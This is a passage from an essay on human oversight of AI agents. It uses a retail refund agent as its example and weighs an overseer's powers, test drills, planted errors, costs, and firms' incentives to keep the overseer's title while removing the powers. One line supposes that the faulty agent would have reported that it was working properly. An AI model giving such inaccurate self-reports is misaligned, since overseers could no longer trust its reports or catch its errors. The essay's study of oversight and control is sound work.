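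An owner in this role would have tested the new model on past requests first, so the week 9 update would probably never have reached customers. If the vendor had changed the model without telling anyone, the daily checks would have been the main defence. An owner who recognised half the errors would have found one after about ten days on average, when the agent had made about 40 wrong decisions rather than 196. This estimate assumes that the planted errors and the quiet hour would lead the owner to recognise half the errors, which nobody has shown for refunds.

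Judging what the owner deserved would also be much easier. An owner who read every decision properly and missed a subtle error would have to explain how they checked, and might suggest a better method, but wouldn't deserve punishment. An owner who signed for decisions they never opened would deserve punishment. If the executive had cancelled the day for testing, the executive would have to explain why.

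### Whether firms will keep the title and drop the powers

A serious objection is that firms won't accept these arrangements. The role takes up staff time, sometimes requires stopping a profitable system, and lets a fairly junior employee interrupt an executive's project. A firm under pressure might leave the owner's name on the register but cancel the quiet hour and require permission for every pause. The owner would then be worse off than if the role had never existed, because they would be on record as having powers they no longer had.

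*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a related pattern, "Kick the Can", in which organisations displace responsibility onto operators and users. In AI, calling a system "human-in-the-loop" shifts liability to users or contractors, while providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. A firm that behaves this way would use a well-written role mainly to protect itself from blame.

Companies also resist recurring checks when lives are at stake. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a full inspection of driverless vehicles every 90 days is disproportionate, because they continuously diagnose themselves and already undergo other inspections. It also considers a physical test drive before operation not strictly necessary. Some of its requests are reasonable, such as not making operators supply register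 entries that the authorities can look up. But self-diagnosis can detect only the kinds of fault that designers prepared the system to detect. The refund agent gave no warning for seven weeks, and would probably have reported that it was working properly.

The refund role costs less than the objection suggests. The original checks already took seven hours a week, if the owner did them properly. The new role takes about ten, plus an hour for the colleague who plants the errors, so the retailer pays for four more hours, or £80 a week. Deciding every refund by hand would cost £2,800 a week. If the new role limited one fault like this a year to 40 errors instead of 196, it would save £7,800. That would cover the £4,160 a year for the extra hours and leave enough to test more than 20 updates.

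These figures are favourable partly because checking a refund takes three minutes. Reconstructing an agent's reasoning on a complicated insurance claim might take an overseer an hour. The figures also don't account for the control managers have to give up when the overseer gets these powers, which some will resist even if the role pays for itself.

The law can make a title without powers less useful to a firm. Aviation law and Germany's rules for driverless vehicles both define the role by its holder's powers, so a company that removes those powers leaves the role unfilled and breaks the law. The EU AI Act similarly requires that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary authority. A regulator or insurer could ask for the results of stop drills and planted errors instead of an organisation chart.

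Firms could stage those results. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria, and that standard evaluation methods may be inadequate. They also note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly, which a drill might never reveal. An inspector who chose the day of the drill and interviewed former owners would be harder to mislead, but such inspections would cost more and might be excessive for refunds.

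A simpler rule inside the firm would make any manager who withdraws one of the owner's powers accountable, in the owner's place, for whatever that power could have prevented. For example, a manager who cancels the test of an update would have to explain the errors the test would have found. This gives managers a reason to leave the role intact, as long as the owner has a dated record of the change and the directors are willing to enforce the rule. Prosecutors and newspapers could still blame the owner, since the rule binds only people in the firm.

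Some firms can't afford the role, and a small one may have nobody to spare as a deputy. Aviation law exempts operators from appointing safety managers if a single pilot performs every necessary function. They also don't have to run a confidential reporting system, which would have only one possible user. In a small retailer, one person could similarly be both the owner and the executive, so whoever signs the vendor contract would also see the wrong refunds.

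The company could also give the refund agent less freedom. Koch and Wellbrock describe levels of autonomy ranging from an assistant that drafts text to a fully autonomous system. The refund agent is at the second-highest level, where an agent handles standard cases under supervision and passes on the rest. Koch and Wellbrock recommend this level only once a company has stable measurements and governance. One level down, a person approves each action. A shop with 15 refunds a day could do this in under an hour.

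A firm that will do neither should at least remove the title. It could tell customers that nobody checks refunds individually, explain how to complain to a person, and accept that the company will bear the cost of the agent's mistakes. Customers would be no worse off than under an owner with no powers, and no employee would have to defend having signed off on the agent's decisions. That may be acceptable when a mistake costs £50 and the company can pay it back, but not when an agent sets drug doses. A hospital that can't staff the role properly should limit such an agent to suggestions that a clinician has time to review.
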